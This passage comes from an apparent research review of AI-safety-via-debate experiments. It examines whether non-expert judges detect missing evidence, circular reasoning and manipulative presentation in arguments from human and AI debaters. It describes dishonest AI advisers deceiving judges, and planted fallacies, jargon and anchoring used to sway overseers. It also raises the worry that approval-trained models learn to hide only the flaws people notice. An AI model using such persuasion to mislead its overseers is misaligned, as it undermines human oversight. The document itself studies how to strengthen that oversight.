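Under the same settings, Ought examined nine false claims that the method had accepted (its precision figure implies there were eight). In eight of the nine, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing.

One of these was the argument about the film banned in China. Its premise was that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, and its conclusion was that the reviewer was glad the film's politics were spreading. A judge could have noticed the gap without reading the review, by asking what else about the film might have pleased the reviewer.

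The second expert had read the review but could not point out the leap, because rebuttals had to be quotations. The obvious objection is that none of the subclaims specifies which aspect of the film pleased the reviewer, but no sentence in the review makes that objection. A quotation praising the film's artistry would have helped only a little, since a reviewer can like both the art and the politics. Ought suggested letting critics write rebuttals in their own words but had not tried it.

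In other cases, the judge could not have seen the problem from the quotations provided. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film a movie about "slumming brats". From these quotations alone, the claim is fairly likely. The rest of the review makes clear that the characters are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues are scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. These judges needed to see more of the text, and better reasoning about the step wouldn't have helped them.

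Missing evidence is also hard to notice when readers can see all of the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online participants a picture, a description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

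| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| An important premise or step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Leaving something out raised the share who reported an error by 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. Omissions also hardly changed how much participants agreed with the model's judgement. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but not considered it an error. The categories overlap a little, because Park and colleagues counted some conclusions that the earlier steps didn't support as contradictions. The gap is still large, and it matches the German students' results, where self-contradictions were much easier to spot than unsupported conclusions.

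People can notice an omission when an everyday question leads them to it, as mock jurors did with a missing control group. The argument about the banned film prompts no such question, because its subclaims are all on topic and together sound like a complete case.

### Can undergraduates tell a proof from a non-proof?

Mathematical proofs are a useful comparison because a reader can understand every term and still misjudge whether the argument works. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students read four arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one was a proof.

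Another of the arguments had a gap. It went from n² = 3x to n × n = 3x, then concluded that 3 divides n. The first step only rewrites n², and the second is the whole theorem, stated without a reason.

A third argument proved the converse of the theorem. It started from the right assumption, that n² is a multiple of 3, but its next line, "Then n = 3m", assumed the theorem's conclusion, that n is a multiple of 3. From that line it validly derived that n² is a multiple of 3.

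On first reading, the students judged 15 of the 32 cases correctly (46%), got 8 wrong and were unsure about 9. The converse was the hardest to judge; only two students rejected it at first, and one said she could "see it better than the rest". Selden and Selden concluded that students relied on a feeling of understanding, which was a poor guide to whether the argument proved the theorem.

Most of the errors the students did find were local, such as bad notation or algebra. Most students spent considerable time on a line in the fourth argument that had four mistakes, none of which affected the argument's conclusion. When the interviewer asked how they read proofs, they said they went step by step and made sure everything had support. They apparently meant to check the structure but often didn't manage to.

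By the end of the interview, the students were right in 26 of 32 cases (81%), and seven of the eight rejected the converse. They had reread all four arguments, and the interviewer, who was also their teacher, had asked questions without revealing which arguments were proofs. One student first accepted the converse, then changed her mind after some questions and 30 seconds of silent thought. With only eight students and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time and how much from the questions. The improvement does suggest that non-experts can see more than their judgments after a first reading show.

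Readers can also correctly reject an argument without finding its flaw. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes a 2005 study by Alcock and Weber in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Most of the students did not work out the unstated warrants and check them.

### Where novices and experts look

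Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, used an eye tracker to find out what experts do differently. They gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians.

| Argument | Students who accepted it (of 18) | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| The sound proof | 11 | 7 |
| The gap | 4 | 5 |
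| The converse | 11 | 0 |
| The argument with many errors | 9 | 0 |

All the mathematicians rejected the proof of the converse, but most of the students accepted it. The mathematicians disagreed with one another about the proof with a gap and even about the sound proof, partly because of its style. Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians may not share a single standard for how much a proof can leave out.

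The students were slightly more likely than the mathematicians to reject the argument with the gap. The missing step is that a prime number that divides a product must divide one of its factors, which a mathematician can fill in from memory. Some of the mathematicians who accepted the argument may have done this without minding that the author hadn't. If so, expertise can make a missing step harder to notice, and an outsider who asks "Why does that follow?" may have an advantage.

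The two groups took about the same time, but the students spent 55% of theirs looking at formulae, against 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often (79 times per argument, compared with 53), and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock believe the mathematicians were looking for warrants.

To test this, they counted how often readers of one nine-line argument looked back from a line to the one before it and then returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at places where the reader had to supply a warrant than at places where none was needed. For the students the difference was 5.0. Both groups seem to have had some sense of where a warrant was missing, but the students put less effort into finding it. The result is weaker than it looks, because six of the eight places needed a warrant,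 and people who look back more often everywhere would also show a bigger difference. Eye movements also can't show what a reader was thinking.

Telling people to check an argument may not change how they read it. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found almost no difference in eye movements between people who had to judge whether a proof was valid and people who had to understand it.

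### Does seeing only one step help?

Splitting up an argument lets people share the checking when it is too long for one person. It also prompts readers to ask whether each step follows from the one before, which they might otherwise skip. A student who reads past "Then n = 3m" in the converse argument would have to stop at that line if the screen showed only it and the line before.

The mathematicians' reading habits offer some support for this approach. Inglis and Alcock found no sign that they skimmed a proof for its overall shape before checking the details, though experts often say they do this. On average, the mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) found no skimming with research-level papers either. If experts do most of their checking between neighbouring lines,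 judges who see only those lines may not lose much, although the mathematicians could look back further whenever they needed to.

Some flaws are invisible when nobody sees more than one step. Suppose that one judge reads "The witness is honest, so her account is accurate" and another reads "Her account is accurate, so the witness is honest." Each may find the step reasonable, and the circular argument would then pass under the weakest-link rule. Two contradictory statements can also go to different judges, and a word can change its meaning between one judge's step and the next. These flaws are the easiest to spot without knowing the subject, but splitting an argument can hide them. The flaws that remain visible are mostly missing steps and irrelevant reasons, which Ought's judges often overlooked.

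The wording of the question can also hide a flaw. If a judge is asked how likely it is that n is a multiple of 3 when n × n is, the correct answer is 100%, because the theorem is true, even though the argument with the gap gives no reason to believe it. A judge who already believes a conclusion can also give a high number to a step that does nothing to support that conclusion. This probably mattered little for Ought's judges, who had no opinion about the root claims, but it could matter a great deal in medicine or politics. Asking whether the subclaims give enough reason to believe the conclusion would come closer to testing structure.

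A compromise is to show each step next to the statements it depends on and keep the rest of the argument available. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that does this for the reasoning of AI models. They first surveyed nine experienced users, several of whom couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises in a long piece of AI reasoning. The tool draws a tree of premises and conclusions, and 16 people found it helpful in interviews. But it also flags suspected errors automatically, so the interviews don't show how well people would find flaws from the tree alone. An AI model decides which premises belong to each step, using a method that found 90% of them in an earlier test. If it misses a premise, a sound step will appear to have a gap.

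Ought never asked anyone to judge a whole tree, so we cannot tell from its results whether splitting the arguments made judges more or less accurate. Adding subclaims did not clearly help. Accuracy was 0.65 when judges saw the root claim supported directly by quotations and 0.69 for the two-level trees, but some judges of the two-level trees had more text to base their judgments on.

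## Does it help when an opponent points out the flaw?

Non-expert judges usually reach the right answer more often when they hear two advisers argue against each other than when they hear only one. They may do better because they recognise flaws once an opponent names them, but there is little direct evidence for that. Researchers almost never asked judges what was wrong with the losing argument, and the judges with the best results could also check quotations from a text.

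### Finding a flaw and recognising one

A reader may miss the gap in the engineer's argument for the aluminium bracket, because finding it means searching the whole argument for something that isn't there. If an opponent says, "You tested it in dry air, and it will spend thirty years in salt spray," the reader only has to decide whether the objection is a good one. That seems much easier than finding the gap unaided, and debate depends on this difference.

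A judge also has to reject bad objections, such as a complaint that the tests used 6061-T6 aluminum while the bracket is 6061-T651. Only an engineer would know that this difference is harmless. Both sides in a debate raise objections, so a judge who believed all of them couldn't choose a winner. Mock jurors sometimes react similarly to opposing experts, by trusting both less.

### Critiques and short debates

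In an early experiment that used critics without a debate, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had put in to mislead them. But these readers had the original passage, so they could check a critique's claim that, for example, the summary left out an important event.

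In two experiments published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested people who could check much less. Writers who had read a long passage argued for the right or the wrong answer to a hard question about it, and judges who had not read the whole passage chose between the answers. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, the arguments did not make judges more accurate, although extracts from the passage did. The second experiment added a round of counterarguments, and judges still did no better than people who saw no arguments.

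### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023 with longer debates, in which the judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Each debate was over a question about a science fiction story, about 28,000 characters long, which the debaters had read and the judge had not. Because the stories were fiction, judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they were genuine.

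*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but only AI debaters. For each turn, the debater wrote 16 drafts and another AI model picked the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. The 21 judges came from a hiring platform.

| Experiment | Correct after a debate | Correct after hearing one adviser |
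|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | 88% | 78% |

Khan and colleagues also had the single adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In their experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

The AI debaters in the second row were versions of GPT-4 that argued poorly, especially when defending a wrong answer. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human advisers were much better liars and deceived the judge 40% of the time. An opponent may therefore matter more when the adviser is skilled. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges, who became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive but less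 accurate as single advisers became more persuasive.

Judges who could question the AI debaters between rounds were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The judges had some idea of when they were right. In the 65% of debates where they were at least 75% confident, they were correct 94% of the time.

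Confidence was less reliable in Michael and colleagues' experiment. They scored each judge with this formula:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answered 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 with a single human adviser. Judges with a single adviser were right 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by always answering 50% and stopping at once. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most 0.2 of this. The rest is due to confident mistakes, which lower the score sharply. For example, a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 5% loses 4.3 points.

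### When judges missed what the opponent said

Michael and colleagues also went through the wrong verdicts to see what had happened in each. The percentages they give imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates between humans, and a verdict could have several causes:

- In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence.
- In 38%, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge didn't catch it.
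- In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

The second figure is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how often judges miss a point an opponent has made. It covers only about nine debates, and we don't know how many clear arguments the judges caught in the other 130. These judges also had more practice than most non-experts. All 19 participants both judged and debated, and 12 of them were undergraduates on a university debate team.

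With a single human adviser, the most common problem was instead that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which happened in 52% of the wrong verdicts. An opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. This is an advantage because missing evidence is what Ought's judges most often failed to notice.

### What a verified quotation lets a judge check

Suppose the question is why a captain left her ship. One debater says she panicked. The other replies with a verified quotation from the text: "She waited until the last of the crew was in the boats." The judge can now see that the first debater's explanation fits the text badly. This partly tests reasoning, because the judge has to work out what the sentence implies. But the judge can also check the substance of a claim against a fact that neither debater could have invented.

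Without such quotations, the first debater could reply that the captain was the first to leave, and the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Otherwise, they explain, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. That story might have no structural flaw.

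So the gains in these experiments don't measure how well people judge structure alone. The amount of quotation can't explain the gains either, because single human advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, and the judges they advised were less accurate. But an opponent can choose the quotations that a dishonest adviser would leave out. Researchers would need to test the same debates with and without verified quotations to separate the value of those quotations from the value of the opponent's criticism.

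Judges can understand a story they have not read, but they often cannot understand an expert argument. In both experiments, the debaters had more information than the judge but did not rely on skills or concepts the judge lacked.

### Why a test with non-programmers failed

A group at New York University tried to create a wider gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains why they dropped the project. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. They could search the internet. Five people took part in two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultations with a single adviser.

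| Pilot | Correct after a debate | Correct after hearing one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Easier code, GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder code, Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These scores don't show that debate is worse than a single adviser. The pilots were tiny, and the comparison needed an adviser who could mislead the judge. On easy code, the models argued badly for wrong answers, and Claude 3 Opus often refused or changed sides. On harder code, it defended wrong answers more willingly but also made more mistakes when arguing for right ones.

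The judges' explanations are better evidence of whether non-experts can find structural flaws. One judge noticed that a debater had said even numbers were more likely to be palindromes, then called this incorrect in its next turn. Another distrusted an adviser who blamed the same result on three different lines of code. Neither judge could write a program, but both noticed when an argument about one was inconsistent. Other reasons were weaker. For example, one judge leaned towards believing an adviser because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question.

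A contradiction was not a reliable sign of a wrong answer, because debaters arguing for the right answer also contradicted themselves. A more capable dishonest adviser would probably avoid contradictions. According to the postmortem, such an adviser could in principle invent its own consistent rules for the programming language. A non-programmer could catch this by looking up the real rules, but the judges rarely searched, and some of their searches were for names that had no meaning outside the program.

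### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

Unlike the judges of the science fiction debates, the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had opinions about the topic. Thirty-four had mainstream views about COVID-19, and 34 were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o advised them and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. The judges could question these advisers but had no access to the sources.

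| Protocol and judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64% | 71% |
| Debate, sceptical | 62% | 69% |
| One adviser, mainstream | 63% | 56% |
| One adviser, sceptical | 59% | 64% |

Overall, judges were right 70% of the time after a debate and 60% after hearing one adviser. Having an opponent mainly helped judges who were already right to stay right. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 9% of debates and 23% of sessions with one adviser. A single adviser arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right one.

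The ten-point advantage may be partly due to the choice of judges. The debates came after the sessions with one adviser and included only 51 of the 68 judges. Rahman and colleagues had selected these judges for thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning, and the judges had also had some practice by then. The seven-point gain during the debates is less open to this objection because it compares the same judges before and after.

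The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judges for claims about climate change. It reports that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 percentage points over a single adviser across the two topics.

Judges in the COVID-19 debates had few chances to recognise a structural flaw, because the advisers mostly disputed each other's facts. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify how the advisers argued. Both models detected the use of conflicting evidence in about two-thirds of the debates, but detected an appeal to inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% to 8%.

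### Unfamiliar science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports 507 human judgements on topics such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror molecules. Each person judged one question. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each making three arguments of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the judges agreed not to look anything up.

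Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, once before the debate and once after it. Carro and colleagues kept roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs, randomly removing people from the larger group where necessary. This let them measure how often debate corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

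Accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who saw a debate and then judged the same question again. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

General beliefs were only roughly balanced. More of the people who heard a single adviser began with a true belief than with a false one. The people who saw a debate also started with more wrong answers, so their accuracy might have risen even if they had changed their minds at random. It is fairer to compare how many people switched, which can be calculated from the published percentages.

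| Protocol | Began right, switched to wrong | Began wrong, switched to right |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| One adviser | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

A single adviser moved people toward the wrong answer about as often as toward the right one. Debate changed fewer minds, but mostly toward the right answer. The single adviser also raised people's average confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 in debate.

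Even so, an overseer could not rely on the judges' verdicts. Accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and with 92 people the margin of error is about ten points either way. Judges who began with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so more than half were still wrong after the debate.

One debate helps explain why the task was so hard. It was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. One debater argued that the ban restricted an existing market, because the Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other argued that the research had failed, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Both arguments are internally consistent, so to choose between them the judge has to know or guess whether supersonic airliners were really flying.

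Carro and colleagues also told each debater to follow one coherent line of reasoning that matched its side's general statement. This stopped the debaters from drifting towards the same position, but it probably also removed some contradictions that judges might have noticed.

In a separate test, 89 people saw a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. The debate may have improved their understanding of the whole topic, but the result was not reliably better than chance.

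### Do several judges do better than one?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining people's judgments could correct individual mistakes. They took people who had judged the same debate alone and later sorted them into 72 groups of three. By majority vote, these groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

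Most of this improvement seems to come from the debate and not from the voting. In a pool from the same experiments, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate. If three such judges made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 67% of the time:

0.613³ + 3 × 0.613² × 0.387 ≈ 0.67

The real groups did slightly worse than this, perhaps because a misleading debate tends to mislead several people at once.

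Discussing the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Deliberation did help the mock jurors who heard about the rat studies, but only after a cross-examination about specific flaws gave them something definite to explain to each other. A group has less to discuss when its members are unsure of a fact, such as whether supersonic airliners existed. When people instead discussed the debate with two AI models, one on each side, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

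A person who spots a real flaw may be alone in a group, so it matters whether people in the minority change their answer. Carro and colleagues studied this only with panels of AI judges, which they instructed to start from a true or false general belief. In panels of three copies of the same model, minority judges with the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time.

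The pattern reversed when the panel members were different models with different personas. In panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time, and those with the false belief switched to it 27.8% of the time. The result from identical judges could mean that false positions were more persuasive, which would be a problem for debate, or that models told to hold a false belief held it more stubbornly than models told to hold a true one. We don't know whether people would behave the same way.

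### The same debates with AI judges

AI judges benefited less consistently than people did. The table shows the accuracy of models that Carro and colleagues had not assigned a belief.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | 72% | 48% |

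Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically reliable. Most of these models could probably answer many of the questions from their training data, so a debate added little information. The models also differ from people in too many ways for the comparison to show what made debate useful to people.

Larger AI panels were no more accurate, and forcing three identical judges to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion helped only the seven-judge panels that used different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

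### A right verdict does not show that the judge saw the flaw

Nearly all these results are about verdict accuracy. When there are two possible answers, a judge who recognises nothing will still be right half the time. If a judge recognises the decisive flaw in a share r of debates and guesses in the rest, the judge's accuracy, a, is r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 84% would mean recognising the flaw in 68% of debates, and 57.6% would mean only 15%.

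Both estimates could be far off. A judge may choose the right side because of a quotation, an outside fact or a more confident manner, without recognising any flaw. A judge may also recognise a real flaw in one argument but still vote for it after believing a false objection to the other. None of the experiments tested whether judges could tell real objections from false ones.

Rahman and colleagues asked judges to justify every final answer in writing. Khan and colleagues read the explanations for all the wrong verdicts and found that the most common problem in debates was a weak case from the honest side, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly. Neither team scored the explanations against a record of where the losing argument went wrong, so judges who guessed correctly received the same mark as those who recognised the flaw.

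## Can persuasive presentation hide a structural flaw?

Persuasive presentation can make people more willing to accept a structurally flawed argument, although the effect is modest in most experiments. Greater acceptance doesn't always mean the presentation hid the flaw, because the same wording can make sound arguments more appealing too. A bigger worry is that an AI model trained to win people's approval may learn to avoid only the flaws that people notice.

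### Irrelevant brain science

To measure the effect of presentation, researchers have to keep the flaw fixed and change the words around it. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg et al., 2008) did this with circular explanations of findings in psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants saw these explanations with an added claim that brain scans had linked the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why people misjudge what others know.

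Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. The 81 novices rated good explanations above circular ones, so they had some sense of the difference. Adding brain science raised their ratings of the circular explanations. It did the same for 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not for 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when brain science was added.

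In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) showed about 260 people a good explanation and a circular one together and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equally so.

| Explanations that contained brain science | How often people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

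Random guessing would pick the good explanation a third of the time. People did better than that in every condition, but by the smallest margin when only the circular explanation mentioned the brain. Brain science did not make people less accurate when both explanations included it. No condition included it in only the good explanation, so we can't tell whether brain science hid the circularity or made whichever explanation mentioned the brain more appealing.

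Participants also gave reasons, and in 84% of those that mentioned the brain, they counted it in an explanation's favour. One participant preferred an explanation that "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another identified the flaw, objecting that naming a brain area "just states where the processing is occurring".

In a separate experiment, people rated single explanations from −3 to +3. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones. Adding brain science raised ratings by 0.23 points, and adding empty padding raised them by 0.22. These two effects were independent, and each was about a third as large as the effect of the explanation's quality. Technical terms such as "parietal lobe" raised ratings no more than plain references to the brain. People also prefer explanations that give a phenomenon an empty label, according to *People's explanatory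 preferences for scientific phenomena*.

In a later study, Väth and colleagues had 430 people, from school leavers to professors of neuroscience, rate similar explanations. The good ones averaged 0.89 and the circular ones 0.20, but even some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. Adding brain science raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike in 2008, there was no reliable sign that it raised ratings of circular explanations more than those of good ones. If it raises both equally, it may only lower people's threshold for accepting an argument, as a believable conclusion seems to do.

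The pattern was different in their classroom data, where 887 biology and biochemistry students, over several years, each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2. Adding brain science hardly changed the average rating of the circular explanation (from −0.04 to 0.07) but lowered that of the good one from 0.83 to 0.28, so the gap between them shrank from 0.87 to 0.21.

Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among lay people. The effect was larger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was. An overseer cares more about whether a judge accepts an argument than whether the judge enjoys it, so satisfaction ratings may overstate the problem.

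### Meaningless mathematics

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers, the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added an equation to one of them, chosen at random, along with a sentence from an unrelated paper about a mathematical model that "is developed to describe sequential effects".

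| Field of the reader's degree | Readers | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

On average, readers rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it included the nonsense sentence. They could have seen that the sentence was out of place without knowing any mathematics, because neither abstract mentioned sequential effects. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Even readers with scientific or technical degrees barely marked the abstract down for containing nonsense.

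Eriksson didn't test an irrelevant sentence without an equation, so some of the gain may have come from the extra length. The difference between fields suggests that the mathematics mattered as well.

### Manipulated debates about detective stories

In these experiments, no one argued against the explanation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of presentation in 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each side recounted the facts, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's, using only evidence from the story. Each of the 369 participants read one debate but not the story, then decided who was guilty.

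Liu and colleagues left four debates unaltered and changed how one side argued in the other 64. They altered the side accusing the culprit in half of those and the side accusing the innocent suspect in the other half, to separate the effect of the manipulation from the advantage of being right.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
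| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening as the standard for everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used a fallacy, such as a false dilemma, a straw man or a circular argument | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Added another reason and more supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
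| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Only the combined result is statistically reliable. Just 76 people read a debate with planted fallacies, and the fallacy estimate is compatible with a large effect, no effect or a small effect in the opposite direction, so on its own it doesn't show whether people fall for fallacies in debates. The length manipulation had the largest estimate, but it also gave the judge another relevant reason, which it is sensible to find persuasive.

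The combined figure of 8.6 points is half the difference between how often participants chose the first speaker when that speaker's case was manipulated (66.9%) and when the second speaker's was (49.7%). Participants chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in the unaltered debates, but only 72 people read one, so that baseline could be off by about ten points. If the baseline is accurate, manipulating the first speaker's case did not make participants more likely to choose that speaker, and the whole shift came from manipulating the second speaker's case.

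Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates with six AI models. They kept an altered version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away; otherwise they generated a new one. The debates therefore contained manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Jargon or fallacies that had not been screened this way might be less persuasive. But a debater trained to persuade would also keep the manipulations that worked.

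Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. If one debater misrepresented the other's position, the other didn't object, and judges had to notice the trick unaided, as they would when reading a single argument. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an opponent who pointed out the trick would have cancelled its effect.

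These debates also did little to help judges find the culprit. Judges were right only about half the time, with or without a manipulation. Presentation may matter less when judges have better grounds for a decision.

### Could the judges identify the manipulated side?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed bias, which side seemed more biased, and what kind of bias it was. The questionnaire defined bias as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. These questions come closer than anything in the earlier debate experiments to testing whether people can locate a flaw.

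| Debate | Reported some bias | Identified the manipulated side | Identified the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Fallacies | 54% | 24% | 8% |
| Length | 61% | 35% | 21% |
| All manipulated debates | 55% | 30% | 11% |

People were almost as likely to report bias when there was no manipulation as when there was. In the debates with planted fallacies, 18 of the 76 judges identified the side that used them, and six identified the type of fallacy.

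The figures for type probably understate the judges' ability. The questionnaire never used the word "fallacy" in its options and described this manipulation as a recurring "reasoning shortcut". Someone who had spotted a false dilemma might not have recognised it from that description. But the test was lenient in one way, since the judges didn't have to point to the faulty sentence or say what was wrong with it.

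Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who did not. Recognising a manipulation may help people resist it, but judges were asked about this only after their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had just rejected it. Judges familiar with the type of manipulation were no less likely to choose the manipulated side than those unfamiliar with it.

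Identifying the manipulated side didn't make judges more accurate either. Of the judges who identified it, 52% were right about the culprit, compared with 51% of the rest. We should expect this, because the manipulated side was right in half the debates. A judge who noticed every manipulation and always voted against the manipulated side would still have been wrong half the time. Outside such an experiment, spotting a bad argument helps a judge find the truth only if the side defending the false answer has to use bad arguments more often than the other side.

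Most participants explained their verdicts, and a few mentioned structure. Eight judges of manipulated debates based their verdicts on an inconsistency, and only two of them chose the manipulated side, compared with 63% of the other judges of those debates. This fits the other evidence on contradictions, but the sample is very small, and all eight had read the easiest story.

One debate was about a story in which a diamond necklace is stolen. The side with the extra length accused a colonel, who was innocent but had large coat pockets. The main physical clue was the marks the culprit's high heels left in the carpet. Of the 34 judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. One judge who chose wrongly wrote that the pockets offered "a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet". Large pockets would help a thief hide a necklace,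 but they don't show that the colonel ever went near it, and a judge needs no special knowledge to notice that missing step.

### Does it matter who speaks first?

Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the unaltered debates, at 75% versus 32%. If speaking order caused the gap, it affected accuracy more than any of the manipulations did.

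The design can't establish that, however, because the speaking order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different stories. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. The first pair may have been easier because the culprit's accuser spoke first, or for some other reason.

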